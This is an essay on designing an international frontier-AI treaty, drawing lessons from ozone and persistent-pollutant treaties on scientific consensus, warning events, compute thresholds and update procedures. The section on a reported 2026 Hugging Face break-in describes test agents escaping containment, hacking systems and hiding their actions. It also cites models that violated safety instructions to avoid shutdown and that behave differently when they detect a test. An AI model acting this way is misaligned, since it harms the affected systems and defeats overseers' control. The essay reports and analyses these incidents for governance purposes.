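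Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that is closer to what governments already do and would build on existing work, such as the joint tests by the British and American safety institutes. Government safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine models above it during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the country responsible would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. The treaty's proponents set no formal condition for entry into force, but say the parties would need to include the United States and China.

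This design depends on the institutes' judgement, and the science behind that judgement is immature. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a statement by Britain's institute that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Their proposal also contains two different standards. Under one provision, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The next calls for a pause if they determine that it does. With present methods, an institute would often be unable to reach either conclusion. If doubt meant a pause, the treaty could stop most frontier development, but if it meant permission to continue, the treaty might stop very little. Negotiators would have to decide how to treat doubt before either superpower knew what it was agreeing to.

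They would also have to decide which institutes test which models. The most thorough tests need access to a model's inner workings, which a government may grant only to its own institute. The United States would then have to trust a Chinese institute's findings on Chinese models, and vice versa.

Villalobos and Maas recommend a framework convention with some hard rules. It would cover most international questions about AI in general terms, from risk to benefit sharing, and add specific duties wherever states already agree. They would also like it to list the protocols that parties must negotiate next, perhaps with deadlines.

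| Proposal | Core duty | Institutions | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti: compute cap | Ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulate those above 10²¹ | Yearly conference; agency left to later talks | 60 days after the second ratification |
| If Anyone Builds It: ban on superintelligence | Ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP; monitor chip clusters; restrict research | New agency under a council of 15 countries | Not specified |
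| Scholefield and colleagues: conditional treaty | Audit models above a threshold; pause those that pose an unacceptable risk | Network of national safety institutes | No formal condition; US and China needed |
| Villalobos and Maas: framework convention | General duties on many subjects; specific ones where states agree | Conference of the Parties; a body to verify compliance | Not specified |

### Whether to start with a framework convention

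Villalobos and Maas argue that a broad first treaty could unite governments with different goals. Western governments could get a commitment to reduce risks, and developing countries could get a commitment to share benefits, before anyone had to agree on details. That would help address a suspicion among some developing countries. Dwan told Goldberg that during negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact, they asked whether talk of safety was a way to keep the technology from them, as they felt the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had done.

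Their other main argument is about uncertainty. A technology is easiest to control early on, before anyone knows what harm it will do, and hard to change by the time the harm is clear. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A detailed treaty written in a hurry might regulate the wrong thing, and multilateral treaties are so difficult to amend that the mistake could last for decades. A framework convention would let governments leave the details to protocols written once they know more. In the meantime, ambitious countries could do more than the minimum.

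The case against starting with a framework convention is mostly that it could take too long, and Villalobos and Maas set out much of that case themselves. Governments may treat the minimum as all they need to do, and put off more urgent measures until a protocol requires them. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that if states need a framework convention at all, they are probably deadlocked, so the protocols will be slow and difficult too. The If Anyone Builds It draft rejects smaller first steps altogether, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and is unlikely to get much clearer before it is too late.

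Both sides can cite a precedent. According to Villalobos and Maas, the Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after, while the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after the Vienna Convention. These figures are misleading in both directions because they measure the time between the dates the treaties took effect. Governments finished the text of the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, less than four years after the climate convention took effect, and ratification accounted for most of the remaining delay. The ozone gap is short mostly because the Vienna Convention took effect late.

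The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a more worrying example. Villalobos and Maas cite it as a framework convention that bridged political divisions in the past, and it has features they value, including broad membership, regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols. In 1995 its parties used that procedure to ban blinding lasers before armies had come to rely on them. But they have adopted no protocol on autonomous weapons, because powerful members want those weapons and any member can block an agreement. A list of future protocols with deadlines would not fix this, since members obliged to negotiate could still refuse to agree. The parties in Geneva have just missed one deadline and set another.

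The Council of Europe convention is evidence that general wording does not get a treaty into force quickly. It too is a framework convention, with soft duties, and it needs very few ratifications to enter into force, yet most of its signatories have still not ratified it. If another AI framework convention followed the same course, governments could spend several years getting a vague text through their parliaments before they began work on the substantive rules.

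Villalobos and Maas propose putting specific duties into the first treaty wherever states already agree. However, it is hard to find agreed duties that matter for frontier AI. They suggest banning highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, or that people could very easily misuse. As evidence of common ground, they cite UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and growing support among governments and experts for banning some types of system. But a government can support such a resolution without accepting a ban, and developers now compete to sell AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own.

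A framework convention would be worth the wait if the United States and China would both agree to include one specific duty, such as reporting serious incidents, and to let a majority adopt later protocols. Otherwise, it would probably add little more than a round of ratification. Governments could instead follow the example of the 1985 resolution that reopened the ozone talks, and pass a UN resolution that gives an organisation a subject and a deadline. No country would need to ratify it.

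## Scientific agreement and warning events

A UN resolution to open AI negotiations would need votes from governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs had thinned the ozone layer anywhere. Admirers of the treaty often suggest instead that the science came first, so its negotiators did not face disagreement about the danger. The Stimson Center, for instance, describes policymakers as "faced with the rapid depletion of the stratospheric ozone layer".

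### The evidence on ozone before Montreal

Ozone first became a political issue because of aircraft. In the early 1970s, researchers studying a possible fleet of supersonic airliners warned that nitrogen compounds in the exhaust could thin the ozone layer, according to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999), a review of the protocol's first decade of scientific assessments. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan, who were studying rocket emissions, proposed that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. This seemed harmless because scientists thought there was very little free chlorine in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that holds most of the ozone. A year later Molina and Rowland identified CFCs, which carry chlorine up into the stratosphere, as a source.

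Over the next decade, other researchers confirmed several steps of this hypothesis. They found CFCs in the stratosphere in the predicted quantities and directly observed the form of chlorine that drives the reaction. But they couldn't detect the ozone loss itself, because the predicted decline was small compared with the normal variation in ozone levels by day, season and solar cycle. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the Senate that the forecasts came from computer models whose results changed each time scientists refined them, sometimes contradicting earlier ones.

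In 1984 American agencies began an international ozone assessment with WMO, UNEP, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year and produced the three-volume *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. According to UNEP, nobody could yet clearly distinguish ozone loss caused by CFCs from natural variation. But scientists predicted substantial losses in the coming decades if emissions kept growing, and said recovery would take decades to centuries. Benedick calls this shared body of data and analysis the prerequisite for a political solution. It allowed delegates to argue about how much risk to accept instead of whose figures to use.

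No model had predicted the ozone hole. In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported that springtime ozone over the British station at Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the figures seemed too implausible. Satellites had passed over the same region, but engineers had programmed the computers to reject readings so far outside the expected range. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level without visibly affecting ozone, which began to collapse only when chlorine passed about two parts per billion.

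### What was still in dispute at the signing

In September 1987 the case for controls was still based on a forecast. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years at existing emission levels. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at the ground showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

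While the delegates bargained, scientists on an expedition were gathering the decisive evidence by sampling the air over Antarctica with balloons, a DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane. About two weeks after the signing, they announced preliminary results showing high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In November, a scientific conference confirmed the findings and American lawmakers called for new negotiations to strengthen the protocol, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

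The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA and its partners had formed in 1986, reported in March 1988. Its members reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data instead of just reviewing published papers. After allowing for natural cycles, they found that ozone over a broad band of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent between 1969 and 1986. In winter the loss reached 6.2 per cent. They also rejected earlier reports of a much larger global loss of about 1 per cent a year, because those reports relied on wrong assumptions about how part of a satellite instrument was wearing out.

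Benedick told the Senate that the report implicated CFCs and halons "beyond dispute". The Ozone Trends Panel was more careful. It concluded that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the Antarctic hole, but wrote that the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part," to CFCs and other gases.

Scientists had reached a consensus before the treaty, but a narrower one than people usually claim. Most specialists accepted that CFCs could destroy a great deal of ozone if production kept growing, but had not agreed that CFCs were already doing so. Several European governments treated the uncertainty as a reason to wait. The US Congress had required less certainty in 1977, when it authorised regulation of any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. Benedick negotiated the treaty and has an interest in making the decision look bold,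 but the dates support his account.

Proof mattered more for the decision to eliminate CFCs than for the earlier decision to halve them, which governments based on a forecast. They agreed to elimination only after the findings of 1987 and 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in September 1988 Lee Thomas, who had represented the United States at Montreal, said for the first time that countries must go beyond the protocol, and cited the Trends Panel. The parties adopted a full phase-out in London in 1990.

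### How the protocol's expert panels work

The negotiators expected the science to change, so they wrote regular reviews into the Montreal Protocol. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, the parties must convene panels of experts and set their membership and terms of reference. The panels have a year to report.

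The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up four panels in 1989 and later merged two of them, leaving three. According to UNEP's account of the 1990s, the scientific panel's co-chairs planned each report with a steering group of researchers and recruited authors. Other scientists reviewed the drafts by post, and a week-long meeting then settled the conclusions and the summary. For the 1998 report, 304 researchers from 35 countries took part. A second panel, with 25 members, studied what ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops and sea life.

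The third panel, on technology and economics, was the most useful to negotiators. It had 23 members from 17 countries and oversaw seven committees on subjects such as refrigeration, foams and fire extinguishers. On each committee, specialists from companies, governments and universities worked out which uses could switch to alternatives and how soon. According to the Stimson Center, the panel needed people from industry because assessments of new techniques had often not reached peer-reviewed journals. Those people knew what worked, but their employers had money at stake. The experts presented options and left policy to governments.

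By the Copenhagen meeting of 1992, the technical experts had identified substitutes in every sector that would allow CFCs to be almost completely phased out between 1995 and 1997, and the parties brought their deadlines forward. A delegate who claimed that an industry couldn't manage without CFCs now had to contradict specialists from that industry. At the same meeting, the parties added methyl bromide to the protocol because the scientific panel had identified the fumigant as a significant destroyer of ozone. In 1998, the scientists cut their estimate of how strongly it destroys ozone by a third. Corrections like this give governments that suspect a panel of exaggerating more reason to trust it.

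### The pollutants already had a record

The Stockholm Convention fits the usual pattern, in which evidence of harm comes before a treaty, much better than the Montreal Protocol does. Rachel Carson described DDT's effects on wildlife in *Silent Spring* in 1962, and the United States banned most uses of it in 1972, almost 30 years before the convention. For most of the first 12 chemicals, negotiators could point to harm that had already happened and to countries that had managed without the substance. They argued about DDT because it was used to control malaria, not because they doubted that it was toxic and long-lasting.

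Governments waited for extensive evidence before agreeing to the Stockholm Convention, and by then there were pollution and old stocks that a production ban couldn't remove. For chemicals proposed later, a committee of experts applies screening criteria before the parties decide. A treaty on frontier AI would have to resemble the Montreal Protocol more than the Stockholm Convention, since the worst harms that its supporters fear have not happened and might be impossible to reverse.

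### What AI experts agree on

Two international groups try to establish what is known about the risks of AI. One, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas. They also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes test results less reliable.

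The other group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, after governments promised such a body in the Global Digital Compact. The assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They write yearly reports on non-military AI and shorter briefs on new developments. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, and the United States and China have two members each.

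The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published in July, presents a "broad consensus", though no member had to endorse every point. The members write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. One study they cite found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. They conclude that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

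People inside the companies share some of this concern. In September 2026 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, published a paper on the risks of advanced AI with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and others. Most experts who have studied the question now seem to agree that a hazard exists, because developers can't guarantee the behaviour of their most capable systems.

Experts agree much less about the size of the risk. In its September brief, the UN panel wrote that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others dismiss such outcomes as highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds. Survey answers also vary widely. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on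 the wording, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. These are opinions, and there are no past cases to check them against, whereas scientists could correct their ozone models, which were often wrong, by measuring the atmosphere.

AI differs from ozone most in the remedy. If CFCs were the cause of ozone loss, the solution was to release less of them, and scientists could calculate how much chlorine each proposed timetable would leave in the atmosphere. Negotiators who accept that AI agents might escape control still have to choose among limiting the computation used in training, testing models before release, improving security and changing training methods. Experts can't yet tell them how much risk any of these measures would remove.

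| Decision | Does the hazard exist? | How large, and how soon? | What would reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, September 1987 | Credible to most specialists; no loss firmly tied to CFCs | Models disagreed | Making less of the chemicals |
| First 12 persistent pollutants, May 2001 | Documented for decades | Well studied for most of the chemicals | Bans, controls and destruction of stocks; DDT disputed because of malaria |
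| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Broad agreement that control methods are unreliable | No reliable estimate for the worst outcomes | Disputed |

### The UN panel and the ozone panels

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Oweke writes that the IPCC takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports, and that governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. The AI panel must report every year, and governments don't approve its text. It is therefore faster and harder to censor, but outsiders have less time to check its work, and its shorter briefs get even less scrutiny. The founding resolution set no rules of procedure, so the panel had to write its own. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American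 technology companies.

Having industry experts does not in itself disqualify a panel, since the ozone panels relied on them heavily. The more important difference is that the ozone panels report to the parties of a treaty, who set the panels' questions and must then review the treaty's controls. The AI panel's reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026, but they do not require any government to make a decision.

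The UN panel also lacks technical committees like those of the ozone treaty. Similar committees for AI could estimate what a limit on training would cost, which safeguards developers can already install, and how an inspector would check them. Governments could set them up before they had a treaty. The members would probably have to include engineers from the leading companies because they know the most about these questions, although they also have the most to lose from the answers.

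### The Hugging Face break-in as a warning event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel's first brief, published on 21 September, was about the incident. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026), Bengio says researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system when its goal conflicts with its users' intentions (misalignment), it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it. He says all three conditions have now occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

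The panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The graver lesson is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

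Other experts reject the second lesson. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They write that a harmful shortcut is the logical route when a system has a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They also warn against reading the agents' written notes as evidence of intentions. In their view, governments should hold OpenAI liable, which would not require relying on a contested story about catastrophe.

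Part of this dispute is about words. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "specification gaming" for cases where a system meets its stated objective in a way that violates what people intended, and counts it as a form of misalignment. Tucker and colleagues describe nearly the same thing and call it negligence. It can be both, but the choice affects what a treaty would need to do. If better security and the threat of lawsuits would have prevented the break-in, national law might be enough. If the training methods are at fault, every company that uses them has the same problem, whatever country it is in.

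The ozone hole was much better evidence for settling an argument like this. Farman's group had decades of measurements from the same place, so they knew what a normal spring looked like. The hole returned each year, which gave scientists time to plan an expedition and test rival explanations. Other groups could measure the same air with different instruments, and when the satellite data misled people, the Trends Panel found out why.

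The break-in happened once, in a setup that OpenAI designed, and the company controls most of the records. It shows that such a thing can happen outside a laboratory, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often agents would do it or whether the next model would be more or less likely to. Both explanations fit the facts, since a bad goal in the system and poor security in the test would each have contributed to the break-in. Other incidents have come to light since. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the number of disclosed incidents grows when companies use more agents or report more honestly, even if the systems are no more dangerous.

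Safety institutes could produce a record closer to Farman's ozone record. They would have to run the same containment tests on each new generation of models, in several countries, and publish how often the models tried to break out. Unlike ozone measurements, the results would be harder to trust if models could detect the tests and change their behaviour.

Governments quickly took up the break-in. The leaders who signed the Call for Control cited it two months later. The Center on International Cooperation reports that on 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, and that 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier. At the council meeting, Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". Two days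 later, the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents.

The ozone hole led to less immediate activity among leaders than the break-in did, but governments had already passed a resolution calling for a protocol by 1987. Negotiators therefore had a subject and a deadline, and could use new evidence immediately. The signing at Montreal still came 28 months after Farman's paper, and the talks might have succeeded without the hole, since their mandate predated the paper and most scientists still didn't know how to interpret the finding. Five months after the break-in, it is too early to say that it has failed to produce a treaty, but the meetings it prompted had no draft agreement to work on.

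That is most likely to change through the US–China channel. As The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out, the Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was, but there is no shared definition of an AI incident. If the two governments agreed on a definition and on what each must report, scientists could start to track the rate of incidents per agent in use. A rising rate would be much harder to dismiss as one company's carelessness.

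## How a treaty defines and updates what it controls

With a shared definition of an AI incident, governments would know what to report, but to limit frontier AI they would also need a way to measure it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol measure chemicals in tonnes, weighted by the damage each one does. The parties to the Stockholm Convention have no common unit and decide on one chemical or family of chemicals at a time. Each treaty also has a procedure for changing its controls, and in an AI treaty the speed of such a procedure might matter more than the initial limits.

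### The Montreal Protocol's weighted tonne

A chemical's ozone-depleting potential is how much ozone a kilogram of it destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. UNEP's *Annex A* gives CFC-11 and CFC-12 a value of 1.0, CFC-113 0.8, and halon-1301 10.0. Under the original formula in UNEP's *Article 3*, a party multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's value and adds the results. A country with 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 has 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 weighted tonnes.

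The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. For a group of chemicals, the whole formula is

C = Σ wᵢ (Pᵢ + Mᵢ − Xᵢ)

where w is a chemical's weight and P, M and X are the tonnes a country makes, imports and exports in a year. If a country makes 140 weighted tonnes, imports 20 and exports 60, it has consumed 100, even if half of that is still in a warehouse. Officials can get all three figures from factories and customs posts, so they don't have to find out who owns a refrigerator.

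Producing countries have a limit on production as well as consumption. With a consumption limit alone, a factory could have kept growing by selling abroad. The definitions in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) leave recycled chemicals, chemicals already inside a finished product, and feedstocks out of the count. Feedstocks now leak more than governments expected.

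Because the limit applies to the weighted total, each country can choose where to cut. Suppose the country with 140 weighted tonnes must halve its consumption, at illustrative prices of $5,000 a tonne to replace CFC-12 in refrigerators and $2,000 a tonne to replace CFC-113 in electronics cleaning. If it had to halve each chemical separately, it would replace 50 tonnes of CFC-12 and 25 of CFC-113, for $300,000. Under the basket rule, it can replace all its CFC-113, which removes 40 weighted tonnes, and then 30 tonnes of CFC-12, protecting the ozone layer equally for $250,000. A country with the opposite costs would cut CFC-12 first, and the negotiators didn't need to know either country's prices. The rule also made it easier for Japan, whose electronics makers relied on CFC-113, to accept limits that covered it. However, countries can't trade between groups, so they can't use a cut in CFCs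 to offset extra halons.

The weights are official values that don't change with every new scientific estimate. UNEP's *ODP values* (2016) calls them standard "reporting values". The parties can change them, and in 1995 they lowered methyl bromide's weight from 0.7 to 0.6 (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). The treaty still uses 0.6, although the scientific panel gave a lower estimate in 1998. Keeping the weights stable has an advantage, because if they changed with each assessment, a country could break its limit without using any more of a chemical than the year before.

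### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can use a procedure called adjustment to tighten limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. They must first try to reach consensus under the 1987 text, in UNEP's *Article 2*. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote, as long as the majority accounts for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. The parties later dropped the consumption condition and instead required separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries, which removed the extra weight of big consumers.

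The parties to the Montreal Protocol have always adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government that objects knows the others could outvote it. Governments that object in the plastics treaty negotiations don't face that pressure.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments, which set a date for eliminating CFCs, took effect for all parties on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added other chemicals such as the solvent methyl chloroform, took effect on 10 August 1992. A year later, only 65 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances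 that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

The CFC limits for rich countries changed as follows, as a percentage of their 1986 level.

| Meeting | First limit | Next limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100 from mid-1989 | 80 from mid-1993 | 50 from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 from 1995 | 15 from 1997 | 0 from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 from 1994 | – | 0 from 1996, except essential uses |

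(The London text in UNEP's *Annex I* (1990) also allows 150 per cent for one period. The period lasted 18 months, so this was still a freeze.)

Tolba called the Montreal Protocol a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. The 1987 negotiators built some of the strengthening into the treaty by making the 50 per cent cut the default. Cancelling it would have required the votes of two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for two-thirds of consumption. The United States consumed almost enough to block cancellation on its own.

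### Kigali and a second unit

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are strong greenhouse gases but have an ozone-depleting potential of zero. Under the original formula, a country could therefore use any amount of HFCs without raising its total.

Governments first proposed bringing HFCs into the protocol in 2009 and agreed to do so in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. They had to add a second set of weights, based on how much each gas warms the climate compared with carbon dioxide over 100 years. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) gives a weight of 1,430 to HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, and 124 to HFC-152a. A factory that switches from the first to the second cuts its weighted total by more than 90%, even if it makes the same amount of gas.

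The amendment phases HFCs down rather than out. Most rich countries must cut them in five steps to 15 per cent of a baseline by 2036. Most developing countries froze their consumption in 2024 and must reach 20 per cent by 2045, while a smaller group, mainly of hot countries, starts four years later. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) put the number of ratifications at 169. A year later, by November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, which left 22 still not bound ten years after Kigali.

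### How a chemical gets onto the Stockholm list

The parties to the Stockholm Convention have added more than 20 chemicals to the original 12. Any party can propose a new chemical, and the proposal goes to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, a group of 31 specialists whom governments nominate and the Conference of the Parties appoints.

The committee first screens the proposal against Annex D, which asks four things about the chemical:

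- Does it last? A half-life of more than two months in water, or six months in soil or sediment, is enough.
- Does it build up in living things? The usual test is a concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water.
- Does it travel? The committee looks for the chemical in remote places, or for a half-life in air of more than two days along with a way to get there.
- Is there evidence that it harms people or wildlife?

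The committee may also accept other evidence for the first three, and the convention instructs it to apply the criteria flexibly.

If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile, which assesses whether the chemical's long-distance spread is likely to do enough harm to justify global action. Lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to stop. The committee then prepares a risk management evaluation, which covers substitutes, costs and possible controls, and makes a recommendation. The Conference of the Parties decides, by a three-quarters vote if it can't reach consensus. In 2015 the parties used that vote to list the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's objection.

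UV-328, an additive that protects plastics and paints from sunlight, went through the procedure without any long delay.

| Step | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland proposes it | May 2020 | 0 |
| Committee finds that it meets the screening criteria | January 2021 | 8 |
| Committee adopts the risk profile | January 2022 | 20 |
| Committee adopts the evaluation and recommends a ban | September 2022 | 28 |
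| Conference of the Parties lists it in Annex A | May 2023 | 36 |
| Listing takes effect for most parties | February 2025 | 57 |

Part of the evidence that UV-328 travels long distances was that seabirds swallow it in plastic debris, a route the drafters of Annex D did not have in mind. Other chemicals have taken much longer to list. The European Union proposed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial additives, in 2006, and the parties listed them in 2017.

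A ban usually comes with exemptions, which for UV-328 include some car parts and blood-collection tubes. Under Article 4 of the convention, as published by the Centre for International Law, countries that want an exemption must enter their names in a public register. Exemptions expire five years after the listing takes effect, unless the Conference of the Parties extends them by up to five more years for a country that has justified its need. Once no country is registered for a particular exemption, no country can claim it again.

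Countries can also opt out of the listing itself. A party has a year to declare that it can't accept a new chemical. When it joins, a country may also declare that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies each one, as China and India have done. These opt-outs do the other parties relatively little harm, since a ban in 150 countries still removes most of a chemical. An opt-out by the United States or China would do more harm to an AI treaty.

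### What to count for AI

Training compute, the unit in most of the draft treaties, is simple to estimate. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six FLOP by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers know this figure before training begins, so a government could require notice before the system exists.

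Like tonnage, compute is only a rough guide to harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order in effect weighted it by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for models in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so an operation used to train a biological model counted a thousand times as much. Chemists can calculate a gas's ozone-depleting potential from measurements of how it behaves, but nobody has measured how much more dangerous a biological model is per operation. The thousandfold ratio was therefore a judgement, and other governments could reasonably have chosen a very different ratio.

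A developer can also improve a system without adding to the computation counted for its initial training. It can train the system further, let it work longer on each problem, or train a small model on a larger one's answers. California's 2025 law on frontier models counts later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not the computation a system uses when it works longer on a problem.

Capability is closer than compute to what people fear. A treaty could restrict any model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, however much compute its training used. But testers can't measure a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained, and the results depend on how hard they try and what tools they give the model.

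Benchmarks also become outdated. In November 2023 researchers published GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Specialists in the relevant field scored 65 per cent, and the best AI system tested scored 39 per cent. Ten months later OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored more than 70 per cent on the hardest part of the set. When every leading model scores near the top, a test no longer shows which is more capable. A treaty that named a benchmark would soon need a new one, and governments would have to agree how scores on the old test translated into scores on the new one.

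Deployment, the third candidate, could mean the number of users, the number of agents running, or the kinds of work they do. The European Union's AI Act uses it as a supplementary test. Regulators can consider a model's reach when they decide whether it poses systemic risk, and they presume a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Measuring deployment makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as fraud, but it would have missed the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI was still testing those agents.

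The Montreal formula doesn't work for AI models. A country that exports a tonne of CFC no longer has it, but a company that sends a model abroad keeps a copy, so subtracting exports would be meaningless. The formula does work for AI chips, which factories make and customs officers can count. Governments could weight each type of chip by its speed, as the If Anyone Builds It draft does when it counts clusters in H100 equivalents. Chips last for years, however, so regulators would have to track the accumulated stock as well as each year's additions.

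### Why a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated sooner if training efficiency improves faster. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in two years. A treaty that controlled only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer cover that capability.

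*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range implies a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year, so after two years the requirement in the example could be between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past gain appears only at large scale and that small models had improved far more slowly, which would mean that no single rate applies to every developer.

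Negotiators would also have to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall. If they want to control a fixed level of danger, it must fall as training becomes more efficient. If they want to control only the few most advanced developers, it must rise as the largest training runs grow. A threshold of 10²⁶ that fell by a factor of three each year would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years, close to the caps in the two draft bans, and many more organisations can afford training runs of that size. A falling threshold would become harder to enforce because it would cover more organisations each year, whereas CFC controls became easier to enforce as factories closed.

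### Which procedures could keep up

The next table shows how much less compute a given capability would need by the end of each procedure if efficiency improved threefold a year.

| Procedure | Period | Months | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | Adoption to effect, 1990–1991 | 8 | 2-fold |
| Copenhagen adjustments | Adoption to effect, 1992–1993 | 10 | 2.5-fold |
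| London Amendment | Adoption to effect, 1990–1992 | 25 | 10-fold |
| Kigali Amendment | Adoption to effect, 2016–2019 | 26 | 11-fold |
| UV-328 listing | Proposal to effect, 2020–2025 | 57 | 185-fold |

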